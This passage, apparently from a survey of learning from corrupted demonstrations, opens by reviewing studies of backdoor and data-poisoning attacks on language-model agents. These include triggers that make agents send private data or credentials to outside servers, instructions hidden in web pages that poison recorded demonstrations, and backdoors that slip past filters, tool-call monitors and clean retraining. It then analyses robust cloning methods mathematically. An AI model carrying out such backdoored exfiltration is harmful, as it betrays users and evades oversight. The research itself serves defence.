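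Language-model agents are also often fine-tuned on demonstrations, typically recordings of a stronger model using tools or browsing the web. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues poisoned such recordings so that a trigger would make the agent send a user's private data to an outside server. In a retail task with about 4,000 training examples, the attack worked 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%), 1% of the time with 80, and never with 40. In a web-browsing task with 45,000 examples, poisoning 1% of them made the attack work 99% of the time. The poisoned agents did as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

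Boisvert and colleagues also produced poisoned demonstrations without editing the dataset. They hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the stronger model would encounter while being recorded. The model sometimes followed them, and those recordings went into the training data. Poisoned shares of 2.3% on the web task and 5% on the retail task gave attack success rates of 92% and 100%. The poisoned examples come from a benign demonstrator, so vetting demonstrators would not prevent the attack.

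### A number of examples or a share of the data

The empty-kettle example suggests why an attacker's share of the data may matter little. If the policy class is flexible enough, the policy in a given state depends only on the data from that state, and adding clean data from other states does not change it. Real networks share parameters across states, so they must be trained on some number of examples of a trigger before they learn to respond differently to it. This suggests that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples rather than a minimum share of the data.

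Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

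Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They conclude that attacks get easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to insert a poisoned document while the number required stays about the same.

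Later work on agents supports the idea of a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the number varies. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor made the agent secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The model never learned it reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. For Boisvert and colleagues' retail agent, 100 poisoned examples were enough. So the minimum is not always 250, and it may be higher or lower for another behavior.

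Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then turned each model into a command-line agent through three further stages of clean training, so their backdoor had much more to survive. They then tested whether the agent would run the attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of single tries. Its ordinary abilities were unchanged.

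This limits the earlier result more than it contradicts it. Souly and colleagues measured a simple behavior during pretraining and left open whether it would survive later training or whether complex behaviors need more data. The new experiments don't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this harder attack. With one kind of trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack worked at least once in 32 tries on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rate is far from constant across model sizes, but each figure comes from a single training run. In three repeats of a run with more poison, Hu and colleagues got results ranging from 3.8% to 20%.

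They also found that poisoned documents demonstrating the bad behavior had a success rate of only 3.2% in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for documents that described it in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. Checking the demonstrations is therefore not enough for models that also learn from text.

### Clean data can help the attacker

Two of the 2026 studies found that clean data can make a backdoor work better, so the attack's success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

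In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack was strongest when 30% were poisoned and failed when all of them were.

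They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is the sum of a weight for the task, writing number lists, and a weight for the trigger, the name Michael. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the data determine only the sum:

b_task + b_trigger = 1.

Training tends to put most of this on the task, so an ordinary question that mentions Michael gets an answer in English. The clean lists contain the task without the trigger or the German, which forces b_task to 0 and leaves b_trigger at 1. The effect also occurred in a small image classifier. After training on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch, it misclassified 9.8% of other digits when they had the patch. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch, it misclassified 60.5%.

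Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean data also keep a backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did, and the rest were easier to catch because they misbehaved more often without the trigger. A clean majority protects a learner against ordinary errors, but it helps this attacker because the contrast between clean and poisoned examples teaches the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

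### Defenses against backdoors

Screening the data has worked poorly. Boisvert and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf safety filters over the demonstrations they had poisoned directly, and none caught more than 8% of the bad ones. The filter with the highest detection rate also flagged 52% of the harmless retail examples. On the web recordings poisoned through hidden instructions, one filter caught 69% with no false alarms, but it missed more than 370 poisoned examples, and a backdoor had begun to appear in that task with only 225. The results of Clarke and colleagues also imply that someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may see no effect.

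Another approach is to continue training on clean data, which Souly and colleagues found slowly weakens a backdoor. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, however, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the ordinary success rate from 35% to 45% but left the attack's success rate at 99.6%. The state-by-state view predicts that the attack will persist, because data without the trigger contain no examples of a better action to take when the trigger is present.

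An attacker who supplies the model can make the backdoor even more durable. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) places it in the parts of a robot model that fine-tuning changes least. After users fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack worked 95.3% of the time in one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% of the time on real robots. An earlier attack worked 31.7% and 36.6% of the time, respectively. The backdoored model succeeded at its ordinary tasks 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% for an unpoisoned model.

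Some defenses instead look for the trigger or the bad action while the model is running. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) detects triggers in images by the abnormal way they draw the model's attention. In a model that answers questions about pictures, it cut the success rate of three attacks from about 100% to zero, with false alarms on 2% to 5% of clean inputs. The test did not include robots. Even without the defense, none of the attacks worked when only 0.1% of the data were poisoned.

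For agents, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier picks out dangerous-looking calls, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. Standard alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues tried two general-purpose monitors on their own agents, and both did little to stop the attack. They attribute this to the monitors judging inputs and outputs in isolation, when an action is often harmful only in context. Pallakonda and colleagues' test was also easier, because every malicious call was the same upload.

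## Replacing the average loss with a median

Behavior cloning minimizes the average loss. A median would tolerate more false values, but it can be far from the mean even when all the data are clean. If 60% of people pour 200 milliliters and 40% pour 300, the mean is 240 and the median is 200, and collecting more data does not close the gap. Median-of-means, which dates from the 1980s, is a compromise between the mean and the median.

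### Median-of-means

The method splits the data at random into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. Suppose that 15 people pour water, and that the person writing down the amounts types an extra zero in one of them:

| Batch | Amounts (ml) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195, 201, 204 | 200 |
| 2 | 198, 199, 206 | 201 |
| 3 | 199, 2,000, 201 | 800 |
| 4 | 197, 200, 200 | 199 |
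| 5 | 199, 202, 205 | 202 |

The mean of all 15 amounts is 320, while the median of the batch means is 201. Without the typing error, the overall mean would be 200.4.

If two more errors fell into two other batches, three of the five batch means would be wrong and the median would be one of them. The breakdown point is therefore 3/15, compared with 1/15 for the mean and 8/15 for the plain median. Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard (2020) point out in *K-bMOM* that one outlier in each of a majority of the batches is enough to corrupt the estimate. The method tolerates more outliers when the batches are smaller, and with one value per batch it is the plain median.

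Larger batches make the median of the batch means more accurate. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that with k batches of m clean values each, this median is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 1 − e^(−k/8), where σ is the standard deviation of a single value. Each batch mean is this close with probability at least 3/4, and the median can be farther away only if at least half of the batch means are. If σ is 3 milliliters and there are 40 batches of nine pours, the error is at most 2 milliliters with a probability of more than 99%.

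Keeping most batches clean conflicts with making each batch large. Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon (2020), in *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers*, explain that there must be more than two batches per outlier, so that clean batches are in the majority. If outliers make up a fixed share of the data, this requirement limits batch size, so a larger dataset provides more batches but not larger ones, and the accuracy guarantee does not improve.

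### Robust Behavior Cloning

Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, applied the idea to the losses of a learning algorithm instead of to the data themselves. Liu and colleagues brought it to imitation in a method they call Robust Behavior Cloning. They split the N state-action pairs at random into M batches of size b = N/M and write ℓⱼ(π) for the average of −log π(a|s) in batch j. The method then compares two policies, π and π′, on the same batches:

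π̂ = arg min over π, max over π′, of median over j of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)].

A positive median means that π′ fits the median batch better than π does. The method chooses the policy that its best rival beats by the smallest margin.

Suppose the expert always puts in the tea bag, but 10% of the pairs show someone leaving it out. Ordinary cloning learns a policy π that adds the bag with probability 0.9. Compare it with a policy π′ that adds the bag with probability 0.99. The loss of π is 0.095 higher than that of π′ on a correct pair and 2.3 lower on a wrong one. Averaged over all the data, the loss of π is lower by 0.14, which is why cloning chooses it. But if we split the data into random batches of three, 73% of them contain only correct pairs. The median difference between the batch losses is therefore 0.095 in favor of π′, which is closer to the expert.

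Finding the exact solution is impractical for a neural network, so Liu and colleagues use an approximate procedure:

1. Start π and π′ from different random values.
2. Split the data at random into batches and compute ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) for each one.
3. Pick the batch with the median difference.
4. On that batch, take a gradient descent step for π and a gradient ascent step for π′.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new batches, and return π at the end.

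The ascent step on π′ lowers its loss, because that loss enters the objective with a minus sign. Both policies therefore do ordinary cloning on the same batch, and comparing their losses only determines which batch that is. They need different starting values because two identical policies would receive identical updates, and the difference between their losses would stay at zero on every batch.

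### The two theorems

Liu and colleagues prove their guarantees for a finite policy class Π that contains the expert's policy π_E. They measure error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical policies and at most 1. The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − c₁δ for some constant c₁,

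E ‖π̂(·|s) − π_E(·|s)‖²_TV = O( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ ),

where the expectation is over the states that the expert visits, and τ is the value of the objective when the optimization stops. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, at the same rate as for ordinary cloning on clean data. The remainder τ may not shrink. Liu and colleagues write that it has a part of order 1/b, which they equate with the corruption rate, and a part that comes from imperfect optimization.

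The second theorem turns this distance into lost reward:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ O( (1/(1 − γ)²) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ) ).

Here J is the expected total reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much. 1/(1 − γ) acts as the task length T, so its square corresponds to the T² of compounding error. Liu and colleagues write that this squared factor cannot be improved without further interaction. Foster and colleagues later improved it for some experts, but only for clean data.

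On long tasks the second bound is too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns at most 1, the total reward is at most 100. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, the bound is below 100 only when the quantity under the root is below 0.0001. A remainder of 0.01, the size of a 1% corruption rate, is a hundred times that threshold.

### How large a batch can be

The theorems nominally cover any corruption rate ε below one half, but they also require the batch size b to be at most 1/(3ε). Each corrupted pair can spoil at most one batch, so this limit keeps at least two thirds of the batches clean. A batch has to contain at least one pair, so the theorems apply only when ε is at most one third.

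| Corruption rate | Largest b that the theorems allow | Clean share of random batches at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 90% |
| 5% | 6 | 60% |
| 10% | 3 | 35% |
| 20% | 1 | 11% |
| 30% | 1 | 3% |
| 40% | none | 0.6% |

Batches can be slightly larger when they are drawn at random, because several corrupted pairs may land in the same batch. A random batch of b pairs is clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵇ, and Brunet-Saumard and colleagues require this probability to be above one half. At 20% corruption, the largest batch size that meets this requirement is 3, with 51% of batches clean.

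At b = 10, only 11% of the batches are clean (0.8¹⁰). A typical batch has two corrupted pairs out of ten, the same proportion as the whole dataset, so the median batch is no cleaner than the data. The method then behaves roughly like ordinary cloning.

An engineer also has to know the approximate value of ε, because underestimating it leaves most batches corrupted and overestimating it makes the batches smaller than necessary.

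### A case where the first theorem fails

At b = 1 each batch is a single pair, and the median can be far from the mean. Suppose the expert puts the tea bag in first (action A) with probability 0.6 and pours the water first (action B) with probability 0.4. All the data are clean, which the theorem allows because its adversary may choose to change nothing. The policy class contains two policies, the expert's and one that chooses A with probability 0.99.

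The rival's loss is 0.50 lower than the expert's on a pair that shows A and 3.69 higher on a pair that shows B. In a large dataset about 60% of the pairs show A, so the median difference is −0.50 in the rival's favor. No opponent can do better against the rival than a tie, at 0, while the rival beats the expert's policy by 0.50. The objective therefore selects the rival, with τ = 0. An average over the same data would favor the expert's policy by 1.18.

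The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.39, and its square is 0.15. According to the first theorem, the squared distance should approach zero as N grows, because τ is zero and log(2/δ)/N vanishes. It stays at 0.15, so the theorem is false as stated. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a small final value of the objective can certify the policy's accuracy, but here the value is zero and the policy is wrong.

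We could save the theorem by counting the part of order 1/b as a separate error that is always present. But at b = 1 that part is a constant, and a constant bound may be useless because no policy's squared distance can exceed 1.

The mistake is in the step marked (i) in the appendix. Liu and colleagues adapt a proof from *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a sum over all n examples gives an error that shrinks as 1/n. They have only one batch of b pairs, so they multiply its terms by k = N/b. Let X be half the logarithm of π̂(a|s)/π_E(a|s). Step (i) then treats

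log E[exp(kX)] as k log E[exp(X)].

These are equal only if X is constant. Otherwise the left side is larger whenever k is above 1, which is the wrong direction for the proof. In the tea example with k = 10, −log E[exp(kX)] is −1.99. The proof needs a lower bound on this quantity, but step (i) replaces it with +1.82. In effect, the proof treats a few pairs counted many times as if they were many independent pairs. The original proof in *FLAMBE* has no such multiplier, and the corresponding step there is valid.

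### What guarantee survives

Without the multiplier, the same argument works for a single clean batch. It bounds the squared distance by

τ + 2 log(M|Π|/δ)/b.

This holds for any expert in the policy class, including one who acts partly at random. But the error now shrinks with batch size rather than dataset size. With 60,000 pairs, 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the second term falls below 1 only when b is at least 35, which requires a corruption rate below 1%.

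The tea example shows why the result depends on the batch size b. Suppose the available policies include every split between A and B. When b = 1, the median batch is an A, so the method learns to choose A every time. When b = 3, the median batch contains two As and one B, so it learns to choose A with probability 2/3. Larger batches can bring this probability closer to the expert's 0.6.

An expert who always takes the same action in the same state avoids this rounding problem, but the theorem still fails at b = 1. A policy that copies the expert in 60% of the states and acts differently in the other 40% has the same loss as the expert's policy on most pairs. The median difference is therefore zero, and the two policies tie at τ = 0. Errors in rarely visited states, such as the one with the empty kettle, are even easier to miss.

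For such an expert, we can calculate the worst case exactly if N is very large and the optimization is perfect. A policy cannot be selected if more than half of the batches contain no corrupted pair and at least one pair on which the policy differs from the expert. An adversary would therefore overwrite pairs that reveal the policy's errors. At a corruption rate of 1% with b = 33, the learned policy can then differ from the expert's in up to 4.5% of the states, weighted by how often the expert visits them. The limit is 39% at a corruption rate of 10% with b = 3, and 70% at 20% with b = 1.

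By the swap argument, no method can avoid some error. If two experts act differently in a share 2ε of the states, an adversary can make their data look the same by overwriting half of the pairs from those states. Any policy the learner returns will then be wrong about at least one expert in a share ε of the states. The best achievable error is therefore roughly proportional to the corruption rate. The corrected bound has this form up to a logarithm, since the largest b is about 1/(3ε).

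Related theorems have similar conclusions. Lecué and Lerasle proved for regression that once the number of outliers exceeds a threshold, the error is on the order of the proportion of observations that are outliers. *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Jalal, Liu, Dimakis and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same contest between two candidates to reconstruct images from a small number of measurements. Its theorem is more limited than the later one. It requires a "sufficiently small" corruption rate, and its error bound contains the variance of the noise plus τ, without guaranteeing that more data will remove either.

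### Experiments

Robust Behavior Cloning did much better in experiments than these worst cases suggest. Liu and colleagues tested it on four tasks in the PyBullet simulator (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), with a trained agent as the expert. They replaced the actions in a randomly chosen share of the state-action pairs and left the states unchanged. In one kind of corruption, they set the actions to the limits of their range, −1 or +1. In the other, they drew the actions uniformly from the whole range.

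With 60,000 pairs and corruption rates from 0% to 20%, the method earned nearly the expert's reward on all four tasks, while the reward from ordinary cloning fell sharply. A second experiment held the corruption rate at 15% and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Even on the small datasets, the method nearly matched cloning on clean data of the same size. Cloning on the corrupted data did not reach the expert's level even with the largest dataset. The method also did better than Sasaki and Yamashina's, which reweights actions by their likelihood.

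It takes longer to train because every update requires computing the loss on the whole dataset. The table shows how many seconds each method took to reach 95% of the expert's reward.

| Task | Cloning on clean data | Robust Behavior Cloning on corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 88 | 368 |
| HalfCheetah | 174 | 597 |
| Ant | 49 | 134 |
| Walker2D | 159 | 385 |

Liu and colleagues describe the times as comparable, but their method takes 2.4 to 4.2 times as long, even after they sped it up by using several batches around the median for each update instead of one.

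The corruption in these tests was relatively easy to resist because the wrong actions were random and unrelated to the state. The theorems also cover an adversary who chooses the same wrong action every time a state comes up, or who concentrates on rare states, but the experiments tested neither. The experiments also trained the networks with squared error on continuous actions, while the theorems are about a finite class and the logarithmic loss. The published settings do not include the batch size, so it is unclear whether the runs at 20% corruption used single pairs, as the theorems require.

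### Trimmed losses

Using several batches around the median discards the batches at both extremes. A related approach is to discard only the pairs that fit worst. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) defines an estimator of this kind for a family of regression models. Written for a policy, it minimizes

Σ −log π(a|s), summed over the (1 − ε)N pairs that fit π best.

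A simple algorithm alternates between fitting the policy to the pairs it has kept and choosing again which pairs to keep. It may not find the best solution. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) notes that the exact problem is hard in general, even for linear regression. The paper's consistency result requires that the true parameters also minimize the trimmed loss on unlimited data.

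An expert who acts partly at random can violate that condition. Suppose we trim 20% of the clean tea data. The pairs that fit worst all show action B, so 60 As and 20 Bs remain out of every 100 pairs. If the policy can assign any probability to A, the best fit chooses A with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6. The median at b = 1 distorts the policy more, because it would choose A every time. If only the expert's policy and the rival that chooses A with probability 0.99 are available, trimming selects the expert's.

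Trimming can do worse than the median on other problems. Jalal and colleagues compared the two for reconstructing photographs of faces from corrupted measurements. Trimming could return images that looked little like the original, while their median-based method succeeded.

A later method related to trimming replaces the policy's own loss with a separate test of how normal a step looks. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) filters out the parts of demonstrations that a model reconstructs poorly, on the reasoning that expert behavior is the normal pattern, while failures such as sensor glitches are rare and diverse. This again assumes that the corruption is scattered, since a wrong step that appears in many recordings would be easy to reconstruct and the filter would keep it.

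### Offline reinforcement learning with corrupted data

Theorists have studied corruption in more detail in offline reinforcement learning, which also works from a fixed dataset but records a reward and the next state at each step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary change a fraction ε of the recorded steps. For tasks whose rewards and dynamics are linear in d features, they proved that a loss of order dε is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. Their algorithms nearly achieve this limit.

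Liu and colleagues contrast this dependence on d with their own setting, where ε can be a constant independent of the dimension. But the two bounds measure different things, and the corrected guarantee of Liu and colleagues depends on the size of the policy class, which usually grows with the dimension.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when the data do not cover all the relevant states and actions, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown corruption rate ε. This is because the learner must be pessimistic about poorly covered actions, and the right amount of pessimism depends on how much of the data might be false.

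*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) extended the theory beyond linear tasks by giving less weight to uncertain samples. In the linear case, the error from corruption is of order ζd/n, where ζ is the total corruption over n episodes, which matches the known lower bound. If corruption grows in proportion to the dataset, ζ/n stays constant and so does this error. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and Kamalaruban (2024) gave what they believe are the first provable methods for corrupted human feedback. They estimate a set of plausible reward models and choose a policy that does well under a pessimistic model from that set.

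Practical methods borrow other tools from robust statistics. Robust IQL, from *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2024), uses the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared error for large errors. It also uses quantile estimators, which balance the penalty on corrupted data against the stability of training. In that paper's tests, it performed well under several kinds of corruption. However, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that Robust IQL's performance still drops significantly when observations, or several elements of the data at once, are corrupted. Training it to find solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters improved its results under both random and adversarial corruption.

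## Weighting actions by likelihood or with a classifier

Medians and trimmed losses leave out some of the data. Another approach keeps every state-action pair but gives doubtful ones less weight. Without labels, the weights have to come from something learned from the demonstrations, such as a policy already cloned from them or a classifier trained to tell good behavior from bad.

### Learning from the previous clone

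Sasaki and Yamashina's Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND) uses a policy to weight the demonstrated actions. It assumes that the demonstrator lapses at random, with a small probability η at each step.

They prove a lower bound on the demonstrator's reward that contains the factor

(1/T) Σ (1 − η)ᵗ, summed over t from 0 to T − 1,

which is the probability of having had no lapse so far, averaged over the task. For a task of 200 steps, the factor is 0.43 when η is 1% and 0.10 when it is 5%. The bound for a cloned policy has the same form, with the policy's own rate of wrong actions in place of η. BCND tries to push that rate below the demonstrator's:

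1. Split the data into five parts, clone a policy from each, and average the five policies' action probabilities. This average is the ensemble.
2. Weight each recorded pair by the probability that the ensemble gives to the recorded action.
3. Train five new policies from scratch on the weighted data.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The effect is easiest to see in a single state with a table of possible actions. Let p(a) be the share of the data in that state that shows action a. The new policy maximizes

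Σ p(a) π_old(a) log π(a),

subject to its probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the ratio p(a) π_old(a) / π(a) is the same for every action, so

π_new(a) = p(a) π_old(a) / Σ p(b) π_old(b),

where the sum runs over all actions b. The new probability is proportional to the action's share of the data times its old probability.

Suppose that 60% of the recorded actions in a state are correct and the other 40% all show the same mistake. The first round is ordinary cloning, which gives the correct action a probability of 0.6. The second gives it 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, and the next three give 0.77, 0.84 and 0.88. Each round multiplies the odds of the correct action by 0.6/0.4. If only 52% of the recorded actions are correct, five rounds raise the probability to just 0.60, and if 90% are correct, they raise it to more than 0.9999.

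With enough rounds, the policy always takes the most common action in each state. Sasaki and Yamashina partly attribute this to a "mode seeking" property of the likelihood loss, but it comes from the weights. The loss alone reproduces the proportions of actions in the data, as the first round shows.

They also exaggerate the expert's preferences between actions that are not mistakes. If an expert puts the tea bag in first 60% of the time and pours the water first the rest of the time, the learned policy puts the bag in first 88% of the time. This is harmless if both orders make equally good tea, and Sasaki and Yamashina want a policy that earns a high reward, not an exact copy of the expert.

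### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the policy can come to favor a wrong action even if a clear majority of the demonstrations are correct. The same derivation applies with a probability density in place of the shares, so the policy comes to favor the highest peak in the data, which can belong to a minority whose actions are very consistent. Suppose that 60% of people correctly tilt the kettle to about 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 40% wrongly tilt it to about 30 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The wrong peak is more than three times as high as the correct one. After five rounds, a fully flexible policy would choose the wrong tilt 99% of the time.

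Sasaki and Yamashina list this among their method's limitations, and it probably affected one of their experiments. They tested three kinds of lapse: uniformly random actions, the expert's action plus Gaussian noise, and an action of exactly zero. The method did worst with the last kind, in which all the wrong actions are identical. However, their networks output a single Gaussian for each state, so they would not behave exactly as in the example above.

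### How well it works

The experiments used four simulated walking and running tasks, with lapse rates from 0% to 50% and a trained agent as the expert. BCND did much better than a single cloned policy on all four. When 30% of actions were random, adding data raised BCND's performance to the expert's level but did little for an ensemble of ordinary cloned policies.

Part of the improvement over a single policy comes from using an ensemble. The table gives scores from a separate test on 50,000 pairs, where 1 is the expert's reward and 0 is a random policy's.

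| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloned policy | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Five cloned policies | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| BCND with one policy | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| BCND with five policies | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

On average, going from one clone to five added 0.24, and reweighting added another 0.31. On Walker2d the full method was still far from the expert.

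In a harder test, Sasaki and Yamashina pooled recordings with 20 different lapse rates, from 5% to 100%, so slightly more than half of the actions came from lapses. BCND still matched the expert on all three tasks, while GAIL scored about 0.1 or less. Only one of the other four methods matched the expert on all three, and it needed confidence labels and practice in the environment. The lapses were uniformly random actions, so the wrong actions were rarely alike.

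The method also takes 25 times as much computation as ordinary cloning, because it trains five policies in each of five rounds. Compounding error remains unless there are enough demonstrations. The experiments used the same lapse rate in every state, although Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that real lapse rates often depend on the state.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* independently tests BCND on four simulated tasks, with Gaussian noise added to 20% or 40% of the states and actions, and reports less favorable results.

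| Method | Pick up an object | Push an object | Rotate a block in the hand | Walk (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloned policy | 44% | 68% | 46% | 4,457 |
| Five cloned policies | 51% | 72% | 51% | 5,171 |
| BCND | 53% | 71% | 55% | 5,145 |

BCND did about as well as the plain ensemble, but its results varied more between runs on all four tasks. On the pushing task, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, compared with 3 for the ensemble. The paper attributes this to noisy samples distorting the weights early in training, since later rounds build on those weights. The test also departs from BCND's assumptions, because the method targets wrong actions and cannot correct a wrongly recorded state.

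### Two successors

Sagheb and Losey describe BCND as weighted cloning in which the previous policy supplies the weights, and note that it falls short if most of the data are not expert behavior. Their method, Counter-BC, can also learn actions that nobody demonstrated. It treats every action within a radius Δ of the recorded one as something the person might have meant. The policy can choose any of these actions, and the loss favors confident choices. Because a network tends to output similar actions in similar states, it learns a simple rule that passes near most of the recorded actions. The method reduces to ordinary cloning when the radius is zero, and if the radius is unlimited, any deterministic policy is optimal, whatever the recordings show.

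Sagheb and Losey report that Counter-BC generally outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of synthetic noise but took about five times as long to train as cloning. It suits small errors by people who are all trying to teach the same thing. Suppose instead that 60% of people reach for the tea bag and 40% reach for the kettle. If the two movements are more than 2Δ apart, no action is within Δ of both. A sufficiently flexible policy then minimizes the loss by choosing the tea bag with probability 0.6 and the kettle with probability 0.4, as in ordinary cloning.

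Sriraman and colleagues provide a guarantee that BCND lacks, but for a learner that can question the demonstrator during training. They assume that the clean expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that no single action has a probability above ρ during a lapse. Their algorithm does not need to know the lapse rate or what happens during lapses, but it needs an upper bound η on the rate that satisfies

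η(1 + ρ) < 1.

This is the same as 1 − η > ηρ, so the correct action must be more common than any wrong one in every state. If every lapse leads to the same action, ρ is 1 and η must be below one half. If no wrong action accounts for more than a tenth of lapses, η can be as high as 90%. The number of rounds of questions needed grows as the inverse square of 1 − η(1 + ρ), so learning becomes slow as η approaches its limit.

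They also trained a small language model on math problems with a larger model as its teacher. With normal settings, the teacher solved 60% of the test problems, but they made its choice of words so random that it solved none. A student trained to clone its answers also solved none. A student trained with one version of their interactive method still learned to solve some. In that version, the student always writes its own most likely next word, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it.

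### RIL-Co: learning which behavior is expert

The other approach builds on GAIL, which trains a policy until a discriminator cannot distinguish its behavior from the demonstrations. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* assumes that a fraction α of the data comes from an expert and the rest from a non-expert. A policy that matches this mixture perfectly has to copy both. In a state that only one of them reaches, it acts like that one, and in a state that both reach, it mixes their actions in proportion to how much data each contributes there.

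The paper's method, RIL-Co, instead trains a classifier g to separate expert from non-expert behavior, and rewards the policy for behavior that the classifier considers expert. A positive value of g means "expert". With labeled data, the classifier would minimize

R_clean = ½ E_expert[ℓ(g)] + ½ E_non-expert[ℓ(−g)],

where the loss ℓ is small when its argument is large and positive. RIL-Co has no labels, so it compares two mixed piles of data. The first contains the demonstrations, with an expert share of α. The second takes a fraction λ of its data from the non-expert and the rest from the learner's own attempts. Let κ be the share of expert behavior in those attempts. The expert share of the second pile is then κ(1 − λ).

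Comparing mixed datasets works if the loss ℓ is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᶻ) is symmetric because this sum is always 1 (at z = 2, for example, the terms are 0.12 and 0.88). The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which GAIL uses, is not symmetric, since the sum is 1.39 at z = 0 and 2.25 at z = 2.

Lemma 1 follows by substitution. Treating the first pile as expert and the second as non-expert gives a risk R_noisy with

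2R_noisy = α E_expert[ℓ(g)] + (1 − α) E_non-expert[ℓ(g)] + κ(1 − λ) E_expert[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − κ(1 − λ)) E_non-expert[ℓ(−g)].

The second and third terms come from data in the wrong pile. Symmetry allows us to replace ℓ(g) with c − ℓ(−g) in the second term and ℓ(−g) with c − ℓ(g) in the third. Collecting terms gives

R_noisy = (α − κ(1 − λ)) R_clean + a constant.

The factor in front of R_clean is the difference between the expert shares of the two piles. When it is positive, the classifier that best separates the piles also best separates expert from non-expert. When it is zero, the piles contain no useful information, and when it is negative, the best classifier for the piles labels expert as non-expert and non-expert as expert.

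For demonstrations that are 60% expert, the factor changes as the learner improves:

| Expert share in the learner's behavior (κ) | Factor with λ = 0 | Factor with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

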